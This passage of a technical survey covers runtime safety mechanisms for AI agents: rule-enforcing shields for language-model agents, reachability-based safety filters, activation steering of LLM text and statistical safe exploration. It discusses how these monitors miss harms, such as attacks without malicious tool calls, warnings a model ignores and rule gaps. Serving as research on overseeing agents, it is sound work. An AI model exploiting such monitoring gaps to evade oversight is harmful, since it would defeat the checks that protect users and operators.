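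Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. The system can back up within an unfinished tool call and regenerate one part of it when using open-weight models, but it has to request a whole new call from closed models.

| Tasks and model | Runs that followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Runs that also completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
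| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The evaluation of Agent-C included 34 added tasks in which the simulated customer asked for something the policy forbids. Without a shield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the retail cases, while no model did so with Agent-C.

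A shield that only blocks actions can leave the agent's task unfinished, so MENTOR also suggests an alternative. In one of MENTOR's test tasks, a user asks for a business-class flight that the travel manual doesn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked any flight. MENTOR blocks the same call and suggests an economy seat.

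Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. The small open-weight model Gemma 4 succeeded on 16% of retail tasks with no shield, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. Both shields used rules from the same translation process, so the gap between them probably comes from MENTOR's suggestions and its use of a language model to interpret free text. The gains varied by model. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26%.

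### What full conformance establishes

Agent-C comes with a soundness theorem. If the log of calls complies with the written rules and Agent-C returns another tool call, the longer log complies too. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, because a call goes through only if a logic solver accepts it. But the proof assumes that the shield's queries to the shop's database return correct facts and that no other process changes those facts in the meantime.

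The reported absence of harm follows from the reported full conformance, because Kamath and colleagues counted a run as harmful only if the agent both completed the forbidden request and broke the policy. They also counted a task as completed only if the agent followed the rules. Some of the improvement in the table's last column may therefore come from runs in which the unshielded agent finished the task but got no credit because it broke a rule.

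A formal rule can also differ from the policy behind it. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula checks the original payment method against the database, but for gift cards it checks only that the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". Another part of the system has to check that the card exists, so satisfying the formula does not by itself guarantee that a refund follows the policy.

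Breaking a rule is not always harmful. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) scored recorded customer-service runs with their own rule checker, ContrAgent. In 97% to 99% of the runs where Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome, it broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A conformance score counts that violation as heavily as issuing a refund to the wrong person.

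### Looking ahead without a model of the world

The water-tank shield forbade opening the valve at 94 litres because its abstract model of the tank covered how the water level might change over the next three seconds. AgentSpec, ShieldAgent and Agent-C have no comparable model of how the environment will respond, so they can't compute the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation.

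Agent-C looks ahead in a limited way, permitting a call only if some continuation of the log could still satisfy all the rules, but it doesn't predict what the tools will return. For example, suppose an agent may unlock an account only if it later locks the account again, and locking requires a supervisor's approval. Agent-C would permit the unlocking because the supervisor might approve. If the supervisor then refused, the agent couldn't finish without breaking the rules. A classical shield accounts for every possible response from the environment, so it would forbid unlocking the account until the agent had the approval.

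MENTOR returns to the game between agent and environment. It turns the manual's rules into a finite graph on which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. A program then marks every call that breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. The graph tracks which requirements remain but does not model how an airline or a shop works.

Unlike a classical shield, MENTOR can also enforce duties, such as completing a booking. It can do this because an agent's session ends with a final call, which MENTOR blocks while a duty is outstanding. To avoid endless sessions, it stops blocking after a set number of calls, which was 25 of the 40 permitted on its main benchmark.

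ProbGuard learns an abstraction from experience. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that reacts only at ten minutes is too late. Their method works as follows:

1. People choose the facts that matter for safety: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination is a state.
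2. A program counts the transitions between states in recorded runs. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps, and at 31 of them it turned the stove on, so that transition gets a probability of about 17%.
3. During a run, a model checker calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one.
4. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

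They tested the method on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini.

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the model, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the model at θ = 0.9 did better on both measures than stopping at θ = 0.5, but the model can ignore a warning.

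In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead with its threshold θ set to 0.7, but at that setting it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

The learned model describes how one agent usually behaves, so its predictions may fail after the language model is updated, whereas a classical shield's guarantee holds for any policy. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun calculate that ProbGuard's statistical guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs in the household tasks, but they used 30 per task.

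### Wrong rules and missing rules

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into rules that a shield can enforce. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. In household tasks, the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so nearly everything they blocked was unsafe, but they missed about 29% of unsafe cases. In driving, o1's rules prevented five of eight violations, while handwritten rules prevented all eight.

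The mistakes made some rules too strict and others too loose. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, o1 banned pouring altogether, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. It applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Its rule about what not to heat on a stove did not cover a kettle filled with wine.

Newer models seem to be better at translating policies into rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy, and an agent using the resulting rules got the same scores as one using handwritten rules. They tested this only on ordinary tasks, not on tasks where a customer wants something forbidden.

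In MENTOR, one instance of Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into rules while another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program finds disagreements between the rules and the labels, and the instances revise both until they match. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. Because both instances are the same model, they could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. ContrAgent instead translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. It also checks whether the rules contradict one another, but this check can't detect missing rules.

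Even a perfect translation of a policy into rules covers only what the policy mentions and the shield can observe. A refund may pass every check on the customer's identity, the order and the card even though the customer lied about returning the goods. An agent can also do harm without any tool call, by giving bad advice or revealing private information in its reply. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR can't ensure the correctness of what an agent writes. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on agents, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Xiao and colleagues also left out policy rules that depend on facts in the database. Agent-C can check such rules, but only because the tools' developers supply functions to look up those facts.

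### Language-model shields on the four tests

Shields work with language models of any size, including closed ones. AgentSpec's checks take only a few milliseconds, but Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds, partly because of the solver and the regenerated calls.

The original guarantee survives in a narrower form. Agent-C ensures that the log of calls obeys the written rules, whatever the model proposes, but not that the agent can always find a permitted way to finish. ShieldAgent gives up hard guarantees in order to tolerate faulty rules. MENTOR restores planning over the rules, but it relies on a language model to interpret free text, and a misreading can lead to the wrong decision.

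These shields have a better record against simple baselines than shields for games do. The obvious baseline is to put the rules in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues compared shielding with this baseline using Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which covers customer service in seven fields.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
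| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form, so this comparison largely avoids the translation problem. None of these studies compared a shield with ordinary access control, in which the refund tool itself rejects calls for unverified customers. Access control would probably work as well for a single rule. A separate shield is more useful when rules span several tools or change often.

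There is little evidence that these shields are used in products. AgentSpec and ProbGuard work with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. ContrAgent was developed from an open-source runtime by Sponsio Labs, a company affiliated with two of the paper's three authors. Developers could therefore adopt these shields, but the papers report results only from benchmarks and simulators.

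## Reachability analysis from grids to learned safety values

Reachability analysis starts from a model of how the world responds to actions and computes which states can, or must, lead to failure. Most shields for language-model agents have no such model. Reachability analysis also handles continuous quantities such as speed and distance directly, whereas the shields for the water tank and Seaquest needed a finite abstraction.

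### A braking car

A car drives at v = 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the car can still stop in time. At 35 metres it hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a collision. The safe set consists of the states from which some course of action avoids failure indefinitely. For this car, it contains every combination of speed v and distance d with d > v²/10.

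To compute such a set, engineers first choose a margin ℓ(s), a number that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failures. Here the margin is the distance to the obstacle. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from s onward. A state is in the safe set if its value is positive. The values obey a rule called the safety backup:

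V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the available actions, and s′ is the state each action leads to. A state's value is the smaller of its current margin and the highest value among the states reachable in one step.

| Seconds of full braking | Speed (m/s) | Margin, starting at 50 m | Margin, starting at 35 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| 1 | 15 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
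| 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | −5 |

A negative margin is how far past the obstacle the car would need to go to stop. Working up from the bottom row, the backup gives every state in the third column a value of 10 and every state in the fourth a value of −5. The car that starts at 35 metres gets a negative value three seconds before its margin turns negative.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. If we added up the margins instead of taking the smallest, the two runs would total 125 and 50. The second total is positive even though that run ends in a crash, because the large margins early in the run outweigh the crash.

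### From a safe set to a safety filter

A safety filter is a runtime check that overrides the policy when the system is about to leave the safe set. The filter predicts the state a proposed action would lead to and allows the action if the value function is positive there. Otherwise, it uses the action with the highest value instead. In the car, the driver can do anything until the remaining distance is almost down to the stopping distance, and then the filter brakes as hard as possible. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because it intervenes only when it has to.

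Braking at the last moment is uncomfortable and leaves no room for error. Filters based on control barrier functions intervene earlier and more gently. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe them as slowing any approach to the boundary of a known safe set. For the car, a suitable function is h = d − v²/10, the distance left over after a full stop. The filter might allow h to shrink by at most 20% per step, so from 10 metres it could fall to 8, then to 6.4. Somebody has to find h before the filter can be used.

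A safety layer is simpler. Kushwaha and colleagues cite one that adjusts each action a robot's policy proposes to satisfy a constraint such as a torque limit. This works well for limits on the action itself. But a layer that checked only the car's distance from the obstacle one second ahead would not intervene at 35 metres, since even without braking the car would be 15 metres away a second later.

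### Exact solutions on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version of this calculation. It replaces the backup with a differential equation for V, which a computer solves on a grid covering the state space. It can also treat disturbances, such as wind or another vehicle, as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. If rain could weaken the brakes to 4 m/s², the stopping distance would be 50 metres, and the car that starts 50 metres away would no longer be in the safe set.

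The guarantee is as strong as a classical shield's. The filter prevents failure for any policy if the equations of motion and the disturbance limits are right and the grid is fine enough.

The grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the braking car (distance and speed) needs 10,000 cells. A vehicle on a flat surface has two coordinates and a heading, so it needs a million. Two such vehicles have six dimensions and need a trillion cells, or about four terabytes at four bytes per cell. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the limit for direct use of these methods at five dimensions. Some researchers had reached seven with very coarse grids, but the numerical errors built up quickly.

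Because safe sets take a long time to compute, engineers often compute them before a robot starts work, assuming they know its dynamics perfectly. Shih, Meier and Rai warn in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that if this assumption is wrong, the set can become inaccurate and the robot dangerous.

A small model is sometimes enough, though. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), a real quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis modeled it as a single moving point. The system also checked its model against new observations and became more conservative when confidence in the model fell.

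### Discounting the safety backup

Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid by estimating V from experience, as Q-learning estimates returns. But the convergence proof for Q-learning requires the backup to be a contraction, which the safety backup is not. Suppose the car has parked 10 metres from the obstacle and stays there. The backup then requires V = min{10, V}. The right answer, 10, satisfies this equation, but so do 3 and −7, so an estimate that starts at −7 will stay there regardless of further experience.

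Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends immediately and its value is the present margin. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, one update moves an estimate of −7 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−7) = −5.3. Each further update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 10.

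The disadvantage is that distant failures count for less. For the car that starts braking at 35 metres, the true value is −5. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about +2, so a filter that relied on it would treat the car as safe even though it cannot stop in time. With γ = 0.99, the value is −4.3 and the filter would correctly treat the car as unsafe, but each update closes only a hundredth of the gap. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that such formulations obtain their contraction by changing what reachability means. It proposes an operator that is a contraction and still places the boundary between safe and unsafe states correctly.

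Fisac and colleagues compared safe sets computed by Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions, then used neural networks on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. At 100 cells per dimension, a grid for the 18-dimensional system would need 10³⁶ cells.

The contraction guarantees that a table of values converges to the discounted solution, but as with ordinary Q-learning, this guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that learned methods need many samples and can forget what they learned earlier, which makes safety hard to guarantee within a limited number of training steps.

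One response, from Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, is to treat the network's emergency policy as an "untrusted oracle" and put it under a supervisor's control. A supervisor could, for example, simulate the emergency policy before each action and permit the action only if the simulation ends safely. The guarantee then depends on the supervisor's model of the world rather than on the network's accuracy.

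### DeepReach

Bansal and Tomlin kept the differential equation and replaced only the grid. Their method, DeepReach, trains a network that takes a state and a time as input and outputs V. It needs no trial runs and no examples of correct values:

1. Pick random states and times.
2. Measure how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at those points.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the discrepancy.

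Training starts at the end of the time horizon, where V equals the margin, and gradually works backward. The equation contains both the values and the slopes of V, so the network has to approximate both accurately. Networks built from sine functions did so, while the more common types had errors about ten times as large.

| Problem | Dimensions | Training time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
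| A pursuer and an evader, in relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours | 0.43% of the volume misclassified |
| The same two vehicles, in separate coordinates | 6 | 17 hours | About as accurate as in three dimensions |
| A pursuer and two evaders | 9 | 20 hours | Found dangers that a pairwise analysis misses |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 25 hours | Avoided collisions in the scenarios shown |

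In the nine-dimensional case, DeepReach analyzed all three vehicles together and found positions from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. Analyzing each pair of vehicles separately misses these positions.

The six-dimensional problem is the three-dimensional one written with redundant coordinates, so the result is weaker evidence of scaling than six dimensions would normally be. In nine and ten dimensions there was no exact solution to compare with, so the evidence consists of simulated examples. Bansal and Tomlin suspect that many robot problems have a simple structure that the network can exploit, and they don't in general expect DeepReach to overcome the growth in computation with dimension.

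DeepReach also loses the safety guarantee, because the network will make some errors. If it overestimates V near the boundary, the filter will let the agent leave the safe set.

### Bounding the errors of a learned solution

A learned solution can be tested against itself. If the network assigns a state a positive value, the emergency policy derived from the same network should be able to keep the agent safe from there. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use this to correct the safe set:

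1. Sample N states that the network calls safe.
2. Simulate the emergency policy from each one.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold for "safe" to the highest value among the failures, and repeat.
4. Stop when a whole sample passes.

If the number of samples N is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of the final set is unsafe. In their example, ε was 0.1% and β was 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 samples. They deliberately undertrained the network, giving it 8,000 rounds of training instead of 100,000. The procedure still finished after four iterations, having raised the threshold from 0 to 0.37.

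A single failure in the sample forces this method to shrink the safe set. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore allow some failures and weaken the guarantee accordingly. On a nine-dimensional problem with three cars, lowering the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the assured safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, but made the permitted unsafe fraction 26 times as large.

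Both guarantees are about a fraction of the volume, not a fraction of the agent's time. A policy trained for reward may steer the agent to the boundary of the safe set, because the shortest route often lies there. If the remaining errors are there too, the agent could encounter them far more often than they would appear in a random sample.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, removed this weakness by replacing the sample with a proof. They use a logic solver to bound how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation anywhere in the region, then use that bound to calculate how far the learned safe set can be from the true one. When the solver finds too large a violation, they retrain the network on it. They believe this is the first approach to give soundness guarantees for learned reachable sets of continuous systems. All three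 checks still assume that the equations of motion are correct.

### Safety values from camera images

Nobody can write down equations of motion for a bag of sweets, or a formula for how close it is to spilling. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns both from images. Its world model predicts latent states, which are lists of numbers that summarise images. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe supplies the safety margin. Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted safety equation inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to fail again while it learns the filter.

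The image-based filter was first tested on a simulated car problem with a known solution. The latent state had 544 dimensions, although the car's state has three. Out of 250 starting states where avoiding the obstacle was possible, the image-based filter avoided it in 240, and a learned filter that received the car's true position avoided it in 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a policy trained with a penalty for falling blocks, and with SQRL, a filter that learns the probability of a violation. They ran each method 50 times.

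| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one run, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. The penalty policy came from a search over reward weights, which makes it a stronger baseline than most in safe reinforcement learning. Nakamura and colleagues note, though, that more tuning might have improved it.

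A real robot arm then had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Without the filter, a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4, and in 3 of those it dropped a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

The filter still worked on Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model represented the new bags as similar but could not predict how they would move.

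The theory guarantees only that the robot will do as much as it can to avoid failure as its world model represents it. In practice the method "currently lacks formal assurances", because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. The world model also needs examples of failures in its training data before it can predict them. For the Skittles task, people recorded 150 demonstrations in which sweets were spilled, but collecting such examples would be unacceptable if the failure were a serious injury.

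Each new constraint also requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this by training a filter that takes the constraint as an input, so a user can provide an image of what to avoid. *CrossSafe* (2026) works toward latent filters that transfer between robot bodies.

### Steering text away from unsafe states

The same equation can predict whether a language model's text will become offensive if the model's internal activations serve as the latent state. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) trained a small network to estimate the value from the activations at layer 20. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to an existing classifier trained on tweets.

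BRT-Align checks the safety value at each token. If the value falls below a threshold, the method tries small random changes to the activations and applies the one that gives the highest value. The equation has no maximum over actions because the value describes what the model will do without intervention. The value therefore predicts a failure but does not establish that failure is unavoidable. The analysis also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, whereas deployed models often choose at random among several.

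They compared BRT-Align with SaP, the polytope method described earlier, and with RE-Control, which also learns a value function but aims to increase a safety reward. On prompts that had led to unsafe text without steering, these percentages of the steered answers were safe:

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama2-7B | 19% | 48% | 73% |
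| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% |

BRT-Align was also faster than both alternatives. As a monitor, it gave warning 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. With Llama 2, it flagged 98% of unsafe completions, but also 25% of safe ones. On one test set, about 14% of Llama 2's completions were unsafe. If the same rates applied there, 1,000 completions would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

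The same classifier defines failure, trains the value network and scores the results, so the table measures how well steering satisfies that classifier. Polite instructions for something dangerous might well pass. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that harm takes many forms besides offensive language. Some of the steered text makes little sense. In one of their examples, steering turned a sentence heading toward sexual violence into a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

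*GenCtrl* (2026) introduces a toolkit that uses random sampling to estimate which outputs of a generative model are reachable, and it found that control over such models is fragile. A safety filter for such a model can help only if some change available to the filter leads to safe text, and no grid calculation has established that such a change always exists.

### Guardrails that recover

Karnik and Bansal measured failure in the text, but the safety of an agent that acts depends on the consequences of its actions. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that refusing to act can also be dangerous, for instance when a car is approaching an obstacle at high speed. They build a guardrail, ReGuard, by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the discounted safety equation. The state is a text description, while the margin comes from a simulator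 and measures outcomes such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. The trained model evaluates proposed actions and generates replacements.

In the driving task, a car has to get past obstacles by steering left, right or straight ahead. In the comparison below, each model steers the whole way, so the results measure how well it stays safe when driving, not how well it filters another controller's actions.

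| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The large models had no training on the task, and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason, so the gap is better evidence of the benefit of training on outcomes than of what general models can do.

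When ReGuard acted as a filter around three other Llama models, it again had the highest success rate. The most informative baseline was a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. Pairing this monitor with a good recovery policy barely helped, because its warnings came too late for recovery.

ReGuard has a similar but milder weakness. Of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail, it classified only 56% as unsafe. It classified most situations correctly but overestimated its ability to rescue the car.

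The second task was to keep a shopping cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded with five. Removing the five most expensive items always gives the lowest possible total, but Pandya and colleagues did not include this simple rule as a baseline.

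In the third task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. This raised the share of successful drives from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver responded only to urgent warnings, ReGuard raised the share from 26.4% to 41.6% and learned to use capital letters and stress the danger. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the task tested persuasion more than judgement.

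ReGuard's main limitation is that it needs a simulator with reliable safety signals. Such a simulator is feasible to build for a shopping cart but much harder for an agent that sends emails or changes a company's software.

### Whether filters hold back learning

Oh and colleagues (2026) proved that a suitable safety filter need not lower the best achievable performance. Their result addresses the common objection that filters interfere with learning. The agent can't explore what the filter forbids, and a policy that doesn't take the filter into account may keep proposing unsafe actions, so that control switches rapidly between the policy and the filter.

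They treat the filter as part of the environment. Whatever the agent proposes, the environment carries out a safe action, and the agent receives the reward for that action. A perfect filter blocks every action that could leave the largest possible safe set and changes nothing else. Any policy that never fails passes through this filter unaltered, so the agent can still earn that policy's return. Conversely, any policy in the filtered environment behaves like some policy that never fails. With a perfect filter, the best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return among safe policies in the original one.

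In the six-square grid, a perfect filter replaces each step into the pit with another move and leaves the safe route unchanged, so the best return is still 7.29. A stricter filter that kept the agent out of the top middle square, because it is next to the pit, would make the goal unreachable and reduce the best return to 0.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- A perfect filter exists, and the agent uses the same one in training and in deployment.
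- Every run starts inside the largest safe set, which must not be empty.
- The dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- For learning to reach the optimum, the algorithm must converge on ordinary tasks of this kind.

The theorem requires a failure probability of exactly zero, so the second condition excludes tasks such as Pac-Man with random ghosts if every move carries some risk. Deep reinforcement learning may not meet the last condition even without a filter. The result also covers only the final outcome of learning, so it does not rule out slower learning.

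A learned filter satisfies the first condition only approximately. It can reduce reward if it is too strict and let failures through if it is too lenient. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. The theorem and the experiments show that safety and performance need not conflict with a good filter in place, which leaves the question of how to get one.

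### Reachability on the four tests

Learned safety values have extended reachability analysis from about five dimensions, the limit for exact solutions on grids, to 18 physical dimensions and to latent states with several hundred dimensions or more. Every version needs a definition of failure and a source of predictions, which can be equations of motion, a simulator or a world model. Of the shields described earlier, only those that use a model of the environment require as much.

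The safety guarantee weakens as the system's dynamics are known less precisely. When the equations are known, Solanki and colleagues' solver can recover a proof for a learned solution, and sampling can bound the fraction of the safe set that is unsafe. No such bound currently exists for images and text, and the failures on M&M's bags show that this matters in practice. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still takes the missing contraction as its starting problem, so researchers have yet to settle even the form of the learning equation.

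The comparisons with simple baselines are better here than they were for shielding in games. The latent filter beat a tuned penalty on the block task, and ReGuard beat one-step monitors in driving. The comparisons again leave out handwritten rules, and for the braking car the whole calculation reduces to one such rule, d > v²/10. Reachability is more useful when nobody can write such a rule, as with the three vehicles or the open bag.

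Reachability has come closer to deployment than the other methods so far, because researchers have tested it on a real quadrotor and robot arm. Oh and colleagues also cite learned filters for walking robots, air traffic control and car racing. These are research applications, and no study described here documents routine use in a product. The language-model versions have run only on benchmarks and in simulation.

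## Safe exploration with statistical guarantees

Statistical safe exploration tries to find out where the danger is without causing any failures, whereas the robot arm that learned not to spill Skittles first needed recordings of 150 spills. The agent starts by taking measurements in a small region known to be safe. It moves outward only when a statistical model gives the next step a high probability of being safe.

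### Keeping a way back

Many exploration algorithms send the agent to states it has rarely visited. The proofs of their efficiency assume that the task is ergodic, which means that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Flying a helicopter is not ergodic, because a crashed helicopter can't return to the air by itself.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turned this assumption into a requirement. An agent recalled at a random moment must be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. A novice helicopter pilot who hovers just above the ground meets this requirement, because the helicopter would land safely even if the pilot shut it down. This definition of safety depends only on the ability to return, whereas Safety Gym later measured safety by accumulated cost.

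The agent also has to know which route leads back. Suppose there are two passages, upper and lower. One leads back and the other is a trap, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. A route back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They first find the best route home from every state, penalizing uncertain transitions. They then choose the exploration policy by solving a constrained MDP with linear programming.

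They tested the method on a simulated rover, using real height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
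| --- | --- |
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Even the strictest safety requirement improved exploration, because the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Among the constrained rovers, those allowed to take more risk learned much more.

One objection is that some irreversible actions are good. In the six-square grid, reaching the goal ends the run just as falling into the pit does, so a rule that required the agent to be certain it could go back would forbid both. Such a rule might also keep a rover from ever entering a crater to collect its most valuable sample, even on the last day of its mission. Lowering the required probability permits more irreversible actions, but the rule still doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones. It can also permit harm that the state doesn't record. If the state includes only the rover's position, the rover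 can drive over an instrument and still count as having returned. Side-effect penalties address this kind of damage.

### How SafeMDP expands its safe set

A rover may also break down before it gets stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives each state an initially unknown safety value that must stay at or above a threshold. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given a model of where each move leads but must learn which moves are safe.

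It extends SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm by Yanan Sui and colleagues that looks for the best setting of a system without trying an unsafe one. Researchers have used SafeOpt's approach to tune a quadrotor's controller. SafeOpt can switch directly between any two settings, whereas a rover has to drive through the places in between.

Both algorithms need safety to vary smoothly. Suppose an agent in a corridor measures a safety value of 0.6 in its cell, the threshold is 0.3, and the value can change by at most 0.1 per cell. A cell k steps away then has a value of at least 0.6 − 0.1k. For k = 3 this is 0.3, so one measurement certifies every cell within three steps. A cell four steps away could have a value as low as 0.2. The agent can then move to the edge of the certified region and measure again.

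| Cell measured | Safety value | Farthest certified cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 6 |

The agent stops at cell 6. Cell 7 may have a value of 0.4, and the rest of the corridor may be safe, but the agent can't confirm this without taking a risk.

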